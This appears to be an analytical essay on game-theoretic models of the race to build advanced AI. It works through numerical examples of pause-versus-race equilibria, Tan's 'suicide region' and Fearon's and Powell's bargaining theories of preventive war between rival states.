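| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does. Even if the laggard races, the leader wins 62 percent of the time, and those wins carry no risk of catastrophe. Racing would raise its chance of winning to 88 percent, but each win would then carry a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The laggard has much less to protect, since it wins only 12 percent of the time if both pause. Racing alone raises that to 38 percent, which it considers worth the risk. In the resulting equilibrium, the leader pauses and the laggard races, and the total risk of catastrophe is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

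The leader's restraint makes sense in this model because the danger depends on who wins, and a careful leader that usually wins makes the race safer. In Abraham and colleagues' game, a single racing rival causes the whole loss, so a state facing one gains nothing by being careful.

A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes a pause easier. If the loser keeps 0.3 of the prize, the value of *C* at which the laggard in the example stops racing falls from 3.6 to 2.2. If the states are level and σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, a mutual pause becomes stable at *C* = 0.8 instead of 1.6, and the only equilibrium at *C* = 2.2 instead of 8.9.

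Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that a leader may slow down while its rival does not. Their players are firms, though they think the results might apply to competition between the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and danger arises when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. Of their two main strategies, racing and pacing, only racing is stable when the danger is low, both are stable at middling levels, and only pacing is stable when the danger is high. Under pacing, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance in step with safety research. The follower's racing is harmless because the follower stays behind the leader, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model it is the source of the danger.

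Fudenberg and Koh's model also explains why mutual racing can persist at middling risk. In one example, the rival never slows down. A leader that slows down until the rival catches up, and then resumes racing, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is small, but the temporary safety doesn't make up for the lost lead. Slowing down would be better if the rival responded by slowing down too.

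### Where the 15 percent comes from

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent figure to lie between several estimates, and it does not come from a survey. Median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on the scale of extinction or a permanent loss of control. In earlier surveys, the estimated combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. These estimates are for advanced AI in general and do not compare a race between states with a pause. Roussel and colleagues also assume that a paused programme carries no risk. That assumption is at least as important as the 15 percent figure, and the surveys do not support it either.

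The figure also sets both the danger of racing and the advantage that racing brings in the model. If it is 5 percent instead of 15, two level states can sustain a mutual pause only when *C* is above 2.9, compared with 1.6 before, because the danger is smaller. But a mutual race stops being stable at 5.2 instead of 8.9, because racing adds less to the chance of winning. The two quantities should be separate, since in reality a state might skip a lot of safety work for little extra speed, or the reverse.

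### Unequal stakes and different views of the risk

Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same payoffs and the same view of the danger, but a mutual pause can fail if just one state differs. Suppose *c* is 25 and both states start with *T* at 20, so that a mutual pause is stable. If State 2 then comes to regard defeat as a disaster in its own right, worth −50 instead of 0, its gain from racing rises to 0.2 × 150 = 30. This exceeds *c*, so State 2 races whatever State 1 does. State 1 would have kept to a pause, but its best reply to a racing rival is to race. A state that expects to escape most of the damage has the same effect, because its own *c* is lower.

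Governments act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perception has been growing since 2023. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and several set up safety institutes. This is good evidence of concern, but much weaker evidence that any government thinks the danger outweighs the advantage of winning. President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, in January 2025.

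Even two governments that do think so may fail to coordinate if neither knows the other's view. In the example with *T* at 20, suppose that each state privately judges the cost to be either 30 or 10. A state that judges it to be 10 will always race. If each state thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival judges the cost to be 10, it can be at most 60 percent confident that the rival will pause. A state that judges the cost to be 30 needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will pause before it does so itself, so it races as well. Two states that both judge the cost to be 30 will therefore race, even though both would rather pause together.

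## When a larger shared loss does not slow the race

In Abraham and colleagues' game, two states avoid the shared loss if both pause, but if one races, the other cannot avoid the loss, however large it is. David Tan's *The Suicide Region* (December 2025) turned this case into a model of the race between the United States and China. Tan revised the paper in May 2026 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

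Tan wanted to explain why both countries are speeding up even though they acknowledge that AGI could fail catastrophically. According to the theory of real options, which puts a value on the freedom to delay an investment, great uncertainty should make investors wait.

### Going first and going second

Either state can deploy AGI at any time, and the game ends when one of them does. The expected payoffs are:

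- **First to deploy:** (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- **Follower:** *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

*V* is the value of AGI that works as intended, and π is the probability that it does. *D* is each state's loss in a catastrophe, *I* is the cost of deploying, and *S* is the follower's share of the value, which Tan expects to be close to 0. Each additional year of safety research raises π, but by less than the year before. If five years of research bring it to 50 percent, ten years bring it to 75 percent.

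The term (1 − π)*D* appears in both payoffs, because a catastrophe hits the follower as hard as the state that caused it. When a state compares going first with following, the term cancels. Going first is better when

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

This is the deployment threshold, and *D* is not in it. Deployment pays for itself only if the first payoff is above zero, which requires

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

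With *I* = 1, *S* = 0 and π = 0.5, the two thresholds are:

| | *D* = 10 | *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployment threshold** | 2 | 2 |
| **Break-even threshold** | 12 | 102 |

Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of AGI values at which states deploy at a loss. If AGI is worth 5 and the shared loss *D* is 10, a state that deploys first expects −3.5 and a follower expects −5, so the state that goes first loses less. Multiplying the loss by ten widens this range without making either state more careful.

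Two of Tan's propositions contain slips in the algebra. One gives the width of the region as the deployment threshold minus the break-even threshold, which is negative and shrinks as *D* grows. The subtraction should be the other way round. The condition for the region to exist is also wrong, since it depends on *V* although neither threshold does. Requiring the deployment threshold to be the lower of the two gives

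*D* > *SI* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π))

When *S* is 0, any loss creates a suicide region. When the follower keeps a fifth of the value, *D* must exceed two thirds to create one in the example. Neither slip affects the cancellation.

### What cancels and what does not

Tan lists equal losses among the model's simplifications, but the result also holds when losses differ. Each state compares its own loss if it goes first with its own loss if it follows, so a state that expects to lose 1 point in a catastrophe has the same deployment threshold as one that expects to lose 100, unlike in Abraham and colleagues' game.

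The probability of catastrophe does not cancel out, because a failed system brings no prize. If π falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example, the deployment threshold doubles from 2 to 4. This weakens Tan's conclusion that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI, would do little to slow the race. The conclusion holds if governments learn from the disaster only that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. They would probably also learn that failure is more likely than they thought, and would then wait for a somewhat higher value before deploying. They would still deploy far too early, because the break-even threshold would rise from 12 to 34.

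An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the suicide region to Washington and Beijing. It attributes the race to a belief that certain defeat and loss of sovereignty would be worse than a high risk of catastrophe. Tan's formulas assume a milder defeat, in which a follower with no share gets 0 when the rival's AGI works. If defeat instead gives a state a payoff of −1, its deployment threshold falls from 2 to 1. If the payoff is −2 or lower, the state will deploy AGI that is worth nothing to it to keep the rival from deploying first.

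*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Below the critical number, AGI has a positive expected value for each firm. The result therefore supports Tan's logic for a crowded industry more than for a race between two states.

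### What a state avoids by waiting

Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. Let π now be the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal, and *D* the cost of retaliation if it doesn't. A state that holds back gets 0, because peace continues. Striking is then worthwhile only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

This is the break-even threshold from the AGI race with *S* set to 0, so it rises from 12 to 102 when *D* rises from 10 to 100. It also rises as a successful strike becomes less likely, reaching 100 when the chance of success is 10 percent and *D* is 10.

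A state that waits avoids the whole catastrophe in the nuclear case but none of it in the AGI race. This difference depends as much on what the rival is expected to do as on the technology. A government that was sure its rival was about to launch would no longer get 0 by holding back. It would suffer part of the loss from nuclear war whether or not it launched, so that part would cancel too.

In between are cases where waiting changes the risk a little. Suppose a state's own AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Its deployment threshold then depends on how dangerous it believes the rival's would be:

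| Risk of catastrophe if the rival goes first | Threshold at *D* = 10 | Threshold at *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 12 | 102 |
| **40%** | 4 | 22 |
| **50%** | 2 | 2 |
| **60%** | 0 | below 0 |

The cancellation is exact only when the two risks are equal. In the last row, the state thinks it is safer than its rival, so a larger loss makes it hurry. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", which equals *D* times the difference between the two states' chances of success. With *D* at 10 and a difference of 10 percentage points, the premium is 1 point, which covers the whole cost of deploying. With *D* at 100, the state would deploy even an AGI of negative value to prevent the rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

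Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to its competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has described US-led AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian versions. Altman's argument applies most directly to a race between states. If Washington and Beijing both consider themselves the safer developer, both thresholds fall, although at most one of the two governments can be right.

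The 40 percent row corresponds to a state that trusts its rival's precautions more than its own, which is probably rare. But a state's own care can also reduce the risk. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, where only the winner's care affects the danger, a state that pauses against an equally advanced racing rival still wins 18 percent of the time (with σ at 0.1). Pausing therefore lowers the total risk from 15 percent to about 12, which outweighs the loss of speed if the catastrophe is bad enough.

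The race in that model ends when one state builds ASI. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own. If it took no more care than before, the winner's precautions would only delay the danger, and the loss from a catastrophe would cancel out, as it does in Tan's model.

### If neither state deploys

Tan's deployment threshold compares going first with following. It leaves out a third possibility, that neither state deploys for the time being. Suppose this is worth 0 to both, and that if both try to deploy at once, each has an even chance of going first. With AGI worth 5 and *D* at 10, the payoffs are:

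| | State 2 waits | State 2 deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 waits** | 0, 0 | −5, −3.5 |
| **State 1 deploys** | −3.5, −5 | −4.25, −4.25 |

A state that expects its rival to deploy should deploy as well, as in Tan's model. But a state that expects its rival to wait loses 3.5 points by deploying, so mutual waiting is also an equilibrium and the suicide region becomes a coordination game. A state should wait if it puts the chance that its rival will wait above 18 percent. With *D* at 100, that threshold falls to 1.5 percent, so a larger loss does favor waiting here.

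The same payoffs also connect Tan's thresholds to the prisoner's dilemma. Tan calculates a third threshold for a planner who counts both states' losses, which is 22 when *D* is 10 and 202 when *D* is 100. The full range is then:

| The game between the two states | Value of AGI if *D* = 10 | Value of AGI if *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither wants to deploy** | below 2 | below 2 |
| **Coordination game** | 2 to 12 | 2 to 102 |
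| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 12 to 22 | 102 to 202 |
| **Both gain if both deploy** | above 22 | above 202 |

If AGI is worth 16, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma when *D* is 10 and in a coordination game when it is 100. Waiting may be worth more than 0, because safety research continues in the meantime. If waiting is worth 5 and *D* is 10, a state would lose 3.5 points by deploying first when π is 0.5, but would gain 2.5 when π is 0.9.

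The danger Tan describes remains, because mutual deployment is still an equilibrium throughout the suicide region and a state that waits while its rival deploys does not get another chance.

### Keeping pace with safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the players are firms, and restraint can last. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change its speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes.

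A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. The firm also discounts future profits at a rate *r*. Take α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, with the same hazard, *h*, everywhere above the threshold. The firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If both keep pace with safety for ever, each earns 0.4 for every unit of its initial profit. If both race for ever, each earns 1 / (2 + *h*):

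| Hazard (*h*) | Both pace | Both race | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| **0.9** | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing and pacing |
| **1.2** | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

The cutoffs between these regions are 0.5 and 1. If the firms slow down together, each gives up some growth in its own profit but also suffers less from its rival's progress. The net sacrifice is (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5, so mutual pacing is better than mutual racing when the hazard is above 0.5. A firm that slows down alone still suffers the full effect of its rival's progress. It sacrifices (1 − *g*)α = 1, so it will slow down only if the hazard is above 1. Between the cutoffs, each firm would slow down jointly with its rival but not alone.

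When the hazard isn't constant, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing is then the only outcome left at a hazard of 0.9.

The firms can also keep to the safe pace under the threat that both will race forever if either abandons it. Where the hazard is too low to rule out mutual racing, this threat works if and only if both keeping to the safe pace is worth at least as much to each firm as both racing.

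Danger therefore has the opposite effect here from the one in Tan's model, partly because Tan raises the size of the loss, whereas Fudenberg and Koh raise the chance that it occurs. That chance matters to a state in Tan's model too. But Fudenberg and Koh also note that cooperation would be easier if firms cared about the harm to society as well as their own profits. In their model a larger loss would help, because the firms can avoid it by not running ahead of safety.

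Much of the disagreement is about which stage of the race the models describe. Tan looks at the final decision to deploy, when each state assumes that someone will deploy. Tan accepts that a state would wait for the break-even threshold if monitoring could confirm that its rival could not deploy for a long time. Fudenberg and Koh describe the years before that decision, when each side can still respond to the other. They also assume that everyone knows the safety threshold and how quickly it is rising. Governments have no measure of either, and two governments that disagreed about them could each believe that the other was racing.

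### Hidden progress

In the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm always sees its rival's capability. But AI companies often have internal models more advanced than the ones they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a new capability becomes public. During the delay, the capability earns no profit and causes no danger, and the rival doesn't know about it.

A firm that stops pacing can now race in secret until the delay has passed, and it keeps its lead if its rival then starts racing too. In the numerical case with a hazard of 0.9, the firms keep pacing only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. A longer delay would give a firm that raced a capability lead of more than 0.30 and profits at least 36 percent higher than if the two were level, which is enough to outweigh the risk of disaster.

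Pacing can survive more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous. At a hazard below 0.5, pacing fails however quickly a firm can detect that its rival is racing. At 0.6, it survives a detection delay of up to about 0.09. At 1 or above, it is stable whatever the delay, because a firm would choose safety even if it knew its rival was racing. Secrecy and trust in the other side therefore matter most at hazards between 0.5 and 1.

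Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal research could shorten the delay. This would be harder between rival states, which have stronger reasons to hide their most advanced systems.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a harsher case, in which a firm that stops can never restart. Both firms eventually stop if each sees immediately when the other does, and if the hazard at some point exceeds what a firm gains by continuing. Beyond a certain level of technology, a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to stop too, even though continuing would give it sole possession of the lead. Its rival can therefore stop first without fear of being left behind. In Tan's model, the follower can't count on this response because the game ends once one state deploys.

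The ceiling on development is lower when the initial hazard is higher. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for shares of a growing prize while the hazard rises over time. If the hazard starts at 0.2, neither firm goes beyond 3.5 units of development. If it starts at 0.4, the ceiling is 1.7, and at 0.8 neither firm develops the technology at all.

If a firm takes too long on average to notice that its rival has stopped, there is again an equilibrium in which both firms race until a disaster occurs. This is because a firm that stops falls behind and remains exposed to the danger until its rival notices.

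Doubts about the rival have a similar effect. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If both would prefer to stop immediately if the other did, low trust makes every equilibrium a race to disaster. At middling levels of trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria, and at high levels two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm then loses less by waiting until it has seen its rival stop, and if both firms wait, neither stops early. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

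## War as a costly alternative to a deal

A laggard that expects to lose the race may be able to attack instead. The two sides then have something to bargain over, because a war would destroy value that a settlement would save.

For Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the central puzzle about war is why states fight when both would do better to agree on a similar outcome in advance and avoid the fighting. Even if each government expects to gain more than it loses, an explanation has to show what stops them from finding such a deal or keeping it. Fearon considers only rational leaders who take the costs of war into account, though irrationality and domestic politics doubtless cause wars too.

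### The range of possible deals

Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1. If they fight, State 1 wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and the war costs them *c*₁ and *c*₂. War is then worth *p* − *c*₁ to State 1 and 1 − *p* − *c*₂ to State 2. If they settle, State 1 gets a share *x* and State 2 gets the rest. Both prefer the settlement when

*p* − *c*₁ < *x* < *p* + *c*₂

The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to war. Its width is the sum of their costs of fighting, *c*₁ + *c*₂, which is the value that a war would destroy. In Fearon's example, $100 is at stake, each side has an even chance of winning and fighting costs each side $20. Each side therefore expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that.

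Unequal strength shifts the range of deals that both states prefer to war, but doesn't eliminate it. If State 1 would win 80 percent of the time, it will insist on at least $60, and State 2 will still be better off conceding $60 than fighting.

If war costs nothing, both ends of the range meet at *p*. The only split left gives each side exactly what it expects from fighting, so neither prefers it to war. This is the zero-sum case. (States that dislike gambling would still prefer the certain share.)

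The share of the prize open to bargaining depends on the cost of war relative to the stakes. If the prize were worth $1,000 and war still cost each side $20, the range would shrink from 40 percent of the prize to 4 percent. Governments that expect enormous power from AGI may therefore have proportionally little room for a deal, although they always have some.

### Why rational states still fight

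One reason states fight instead of making a deal is private information. Suppose two states are dividing 100 points. State 1 can make a single demand, and State 2 must either accept it or fight. Each state would win a war half the time. War would cost State 1 20 points, and State 1 thinks the cost to State 2 is equally likely to be 5 points or 40.

State 2 accepts a demand for 55 points even if its costs are low, because it then expects only 45 from war. It accepts a demand for 90 only if its costs are high, but that demand gives State 1 an average of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60. State 1 therefore demands 90 and accepts an even chance of war.

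State 2 could try to avoid this by announcing its costs. But even if its costs were high, it would claim they were low to get State 1 to ask for only 55, so State 1 learns nothing from the announcement. To be believed, a state has to do something that a less determined one would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and this can itself cause a war.

Fearon finds the same difficulty before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence but couldn't correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining the war plan would have ruined it.

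In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney expects AI to make this problem worse, since satellite images can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run inside it. In her collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the murky period before AGI arrives, and that fast progress might be safer than slow progress if rivals could observe it.

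A stake that cannot be divided could also rule out a deal. Only one prince could take the Spanish throne, for example, and the dispute over which one led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can add money or other issues to a bargain, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that war over an indivisible prize is already a costly lottery. Suppose two states have even chances of winning a prize worth 100 points, and each would lose 20 points by fighting. Both would prefer to toss a coin, which is worth 50 to each of them, while war is worth 30. But the loser of the toss could still go to war. A decisive strategic advantage looks indivisible because two rivals can't both have one. By Powell's reasoning, however, the real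 obstacle to a deal is that neither can be sure the other would respect an agreement about who gets the advantage or how to share its benefits.

In a commitment problem, a deal would suit both sides, but at least one will later have a reason to break it. Fearon describes three versions. A state may be unable to credibly promise not to attack when striking first brings a large advantage. A state may also refuse a small concession because it would strengthen the rival and invite further demands. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands in 1939 partly for this reason, and advanced chips or AI models might be concessions of the same kind. Finally, a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep accepting today's terms.

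### A shift in power that both sides foresee

Powell argues that private information does not explain every war, because governments sometimes fight even after learning what the enemy wants. In 1939, for example, the British government moved towards war as it grew surer of Hitler's aims, because it was unwilling to accept them. Powell therefore studies games in which both sides know everything about each other, and finds that a large, fast shift in power can still cause a war.

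Suppose a prize of 100 points is available in each of four periods. If the laggard attacks now, it has a 40 percent chance of winning, and the winner takes all four prizes. Each side loses 20 points if they fight. Without a war, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage after the first period, and the laggard gets nothing from then on.

- War is worth 0.4 × 400 − 20 = 140 to the laggard and 0.6 × 400 − 20 = 220 to the leader.
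- If they shared all four prizes 40–60, the laggard would get 160 and the leader 240, which is 20 more for each.
- The most the leader can actually hand over before the shift is the first prize, worth 100.

The laggard therefore attacks, and the war destroys 40 points. The leader would give the laggard 160 points to avoid it, but some of the transfers would come due when the laggard could no longer enforce them, and both sides know this. Fearon stresses that a state in this position fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no later attack.

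Powell's general condition is that war occurs when the shift in power in one period is larger than the value that war would destroy. The leader can secure 220 by fighting now and will be able to secure all 300 of the remaining points after the first period. This increase of 80 exceeds the 40 points that war destroys. (Powell also discounts later payoffs, which this example leaves out.)

The length of the game matters because the leader can only pay out of the first prize, while the laggard is fighting for all of them:

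| Number of periods | War's value to the laggard | Most the leader can hand over | Peace holds if war costs the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 60 | 100 | any amount |
| **3** | 100 | 100 | at least 20 |
| **4** | 140 | 100 | at least 60 |
| **10** | 380 | 100 | at least 300 |

With two periods, peace holds because the leader can give the laggard 60 points out of the first prize and still end up with 140, compared with 100 from a war. A laggard that expects its rival's advantage to last for generations is closer to the case in the bottom row.

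### Which kinds of destruction prevent the war

In the four-period example, the laggard stays at peace if war would cost it more than 60 points, because fighting is then worth less than the 100 points on offer. The leader's own cost doesn't affect this decision. If war cost the leader 200 points instead of 20, the leader would be far more eager to buy peace, but the laggard would still attack because the leader's promises about later periods would be no more credible. The laggard is deterred by the damage it would suffer itself, and being able to do terrible damage to the leader doesn't get it a more reliable deal.

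The risk of a shared catastrophe encouraged restraint in the coordination games, but here it can make war more likely. Suppose the leader's AI would also cause each side an expected loss of 30 points, and a war would prevent that loss. Peace is then worth at most 70 points to the laggard, so it will now fight even if war costs it almost 90. As in Tan's model, this extra motive for war disappears if the winner would go on to build equally dangerous AI.

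Peace can also destroy value, because deterring a rival has a cost every year. Powell points out that most models of war leave this cost out. Suppose power doesn't shift, but each side must spend 6 points per period on arms. Armed peace then leaves 352 points to share over four periods. A war leaves 360 if the winner no longer needs to arm, so no split of the 352 can give both sides at least what they expect from war. Both would do better by disarming, but they may be unable to rely on each other to do it.

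President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. An expensive AI race could also tempt two states to go to war if both expected it never to end.

### The leader's promises after superintelligence

Delaney applies the commitment problem to AI. Other countries ordinarily trade and cooperate less with a state that breaks a treaty. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would by definition be beyond such pressure, so its earlier promises would no longer bind it. Rivals would therefore be tempted to go to war because the leader cannot make a binding promise, not because it has superintelligence. If it could guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone, accepting its lead would be much more attractive than risking a nuclear war.

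Katzke and Futerman are similarly pessimistic. They argue that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that merely pursuing an AI monopoly on power could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes".

Patell and Guest add a difficulty that Fearon's and Powell's models leave out. In those models a state's aims never change, but a real government may sincerely promise restraint and then lose office, so a rival has to trust its successors as well. The government may also come to want more once it has the power to take it.

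### If the shift is uncertain

The four-period example assumes that the laggard is certain of its fate. Suppose instead that the leader gains a decisive advantage with probability *q*, and that otherwise the balance of power stays as it is. In the second case the laggard can still threaten a war over the last three prizes, which is worth 0.4 × 300 − 20 = 100 to it, so the leader has to offer at least that much. Waiting is then worth up to

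100 + (1 − *q*) × 100

Fighting now yields 140 points, which is more than the alternative only if *q* is above 60 percent. If each side loses 40 points in a war instead of 20, *q* has to be above 75 percent.

Delaney puts the chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone gains a decisive advantage at more than 50 percent, while one reader of the essay puts it below 10 percent. An estimate of 55 percent wouldn't justify a war in the four-period example. With ten periods, the threshold for war falls to about 18 percent, well below Delaney's estimate. The reader's estimate is too low to justify a war in either case.

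A government would also have to believe that such an advantage is possible, that the leader is on track to get it, and that the leader would want to use it to crush its rivals. Patell and Guest note that rivals of the United States may doubt the last two. A laggard that was 80 percent sure of each of the three would put the overall danger at only 51 percent.

It would also have to decide when to attack. According to the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, it is hard to imagine a state having good enough intelligence on a rival's progress to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold to watch for. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it, but that an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

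Better-informed governments may therefore be more dangerous. Clark (2025), in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, sees this as a dilemma for AI policy advisers. The race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, but keeping them uninformed hardly seems sensible. Leaders may not need much persuading, as President Trump has already declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### If the shift is slow or temporary

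A gradual decline in the laggard's chance of winning a war is much easier to manage than a sudden one. Suppose that chance falls from 40 percent in the first period to 30, 20 and then 10. The leader can keep the peace by handing over 70 points in the first period, 50 in the second, 20 in the third and nothing in the fourth, for a total of 140. At every stage, the laggard gets as much from the remaining payments as it would from fighting, so it never has a reason to attack.

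IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers a sudden jump in capabilities, for example after a breakthrough in algorithms, possible but surprising given the fairly steady progress so far. If this is right, the gradual version is more realistic. The gradual version also complicates Kreps's case for fast and visible progress. Visibility would reduce the danger from private information, but speed would shift power in a shorter time, which in Powell's model can cause war even between states that know everything about each other.

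Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any lead short-lived. If the leader dominates only in the second period and the old balance then returns, the laggard can expect at least 0.4 × 200 − 20 = 60 points from the last two periods. Adding the first prize makes waiting worth up to 160, which is more than war is worth. If the leader dominates for two periods, waiting is worth at most 120, and the laggard attacks.

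War might not end the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the power-shift explanation doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The four-period example simply assumes that the winner takes everything. If victory only delayed the leader's advantage by one period, the laggard would be fighting for two prizes instead of four. War would then be worth 0.4 × 200 − 20 = 60 to the laggard, which would do better to accept the first prize and keep the peace. Destroying data centres that the leader can rebuild may be closer to this case than to outright victory.

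### Stakes that outlast the shift

In the original example, the leader is 40 points short of what it must offer to keep the peace. It could close the gap by giving the laggard something the laggard will still hold after the shift.

Money is a weak guarantee that a state will keep its promises. Patell and Guest discuss having the United States place assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its word. But they warn that the gains from exploiting a decisive advantage could exceed any such deposit, and that sums that seem huge today might look trivial after an AI-driven boom.

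Fearon suggests that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of its new strength, because this may avert an attack. In the classical balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. In the example, the leader would need to leave the laggard with a 20 percent chance of winning a later war, instead of none. The laggard could then secure 0.2 × 300 − 20 = 40 points from the remaining periods, which is just enough. Sharing AI capabilities might achieve this, but it would leave the leader with a smaller advantage.

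Nuclear weapons may already give the laggard part of what it needs, if they would survive even a rival's superintelligence, as IAPS expects. The laggard might then lose most of its influence but keep its independence. If independence alone were worth 14 points to it in each of the last three periods, peace would be worth up to 142 points and it would not attack.

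## How the option to strike first changes the race

In the bargaining examples, only the laggard considered attacking, and its chance of winning did not depend on who moved first. In many real conflicts, moving first improves that chance, because the attacker may destroy missiles before their crews can launch them, or wreck data centres before anyone can move the AI models elsewhere. The first-strike advantage is how much better a state does by attacking before its rival instead of after. It gives both states a reason to attack, even if both would be content with peace.

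A first-strike advantage narrows the range of peaceful deals. In Fearon's example, two states divide $100, fighting costs each of them $20 and each has an even chance of winning. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning to 65 percent, each state can expect $45 from a surprise attack, so a deal has to give each at least that much. At 75 percent, each expects $55, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. A deal is possible only if the first attacker's chance of winning is no more than 70 percent. A costlier war raises that limit, to 80 percent if fighting costs each side $30.

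### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two states can both prefer peace to any war and still fight. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

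The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contains a simple nuclear version. Neither state can escape retaliation, but a first strike destroys some of the weapons that the rival would use to retaliate. The payoffs, with State 1's first, are:

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **State 1 strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

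If State 2 holds back, State 1 loses 2 points by striking. If State 2 strikes, State 1 loses 4 points by striking too and 5 by holding back. This is a coordination game, in which peace and mutual attack are both equilibria.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back yields −5(1 − *p*), and striking yields −2*p* − 4(1 − *p*). Holding back is the better choice when *p* is above one third. More generally, the condition is

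*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is what a state loses by breaking the peace (2 points here) and *b* is what it saves by striking when its rival strikes (1 point).

Suppose that each state loses only 2 points instead of 4 when both strike, perhaps because each side's attack disables more of the other's weapons. Then *b* rises to 3, and a state should hold back only if it is more than 60 percent sure that its rival will too, so the less destructive war makes peace harder to keep.

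If both sides' weapons were certain to survive a first strike, *b* would be zero and each state would hold back however suspicious it was. The author doubts that any real arsenal is that secure, but imperfect security still helps. With *b* at 0.1, a state needs to be only 5 percent sure that the other side will hold back to do the same.

Fear can also spread between governments that don't know what kind of rival they face. Suppose that 10 percent of governments would attack whatever they expected the other side to do. The rest prefer peace but judge the first-strike advantage differently. Of all governments, 30 percent will hold back only if they are at least 95 percent sure that the rival will too, 30 percent need to be 65 percent sure, and 30 percent need to be one-third sure.

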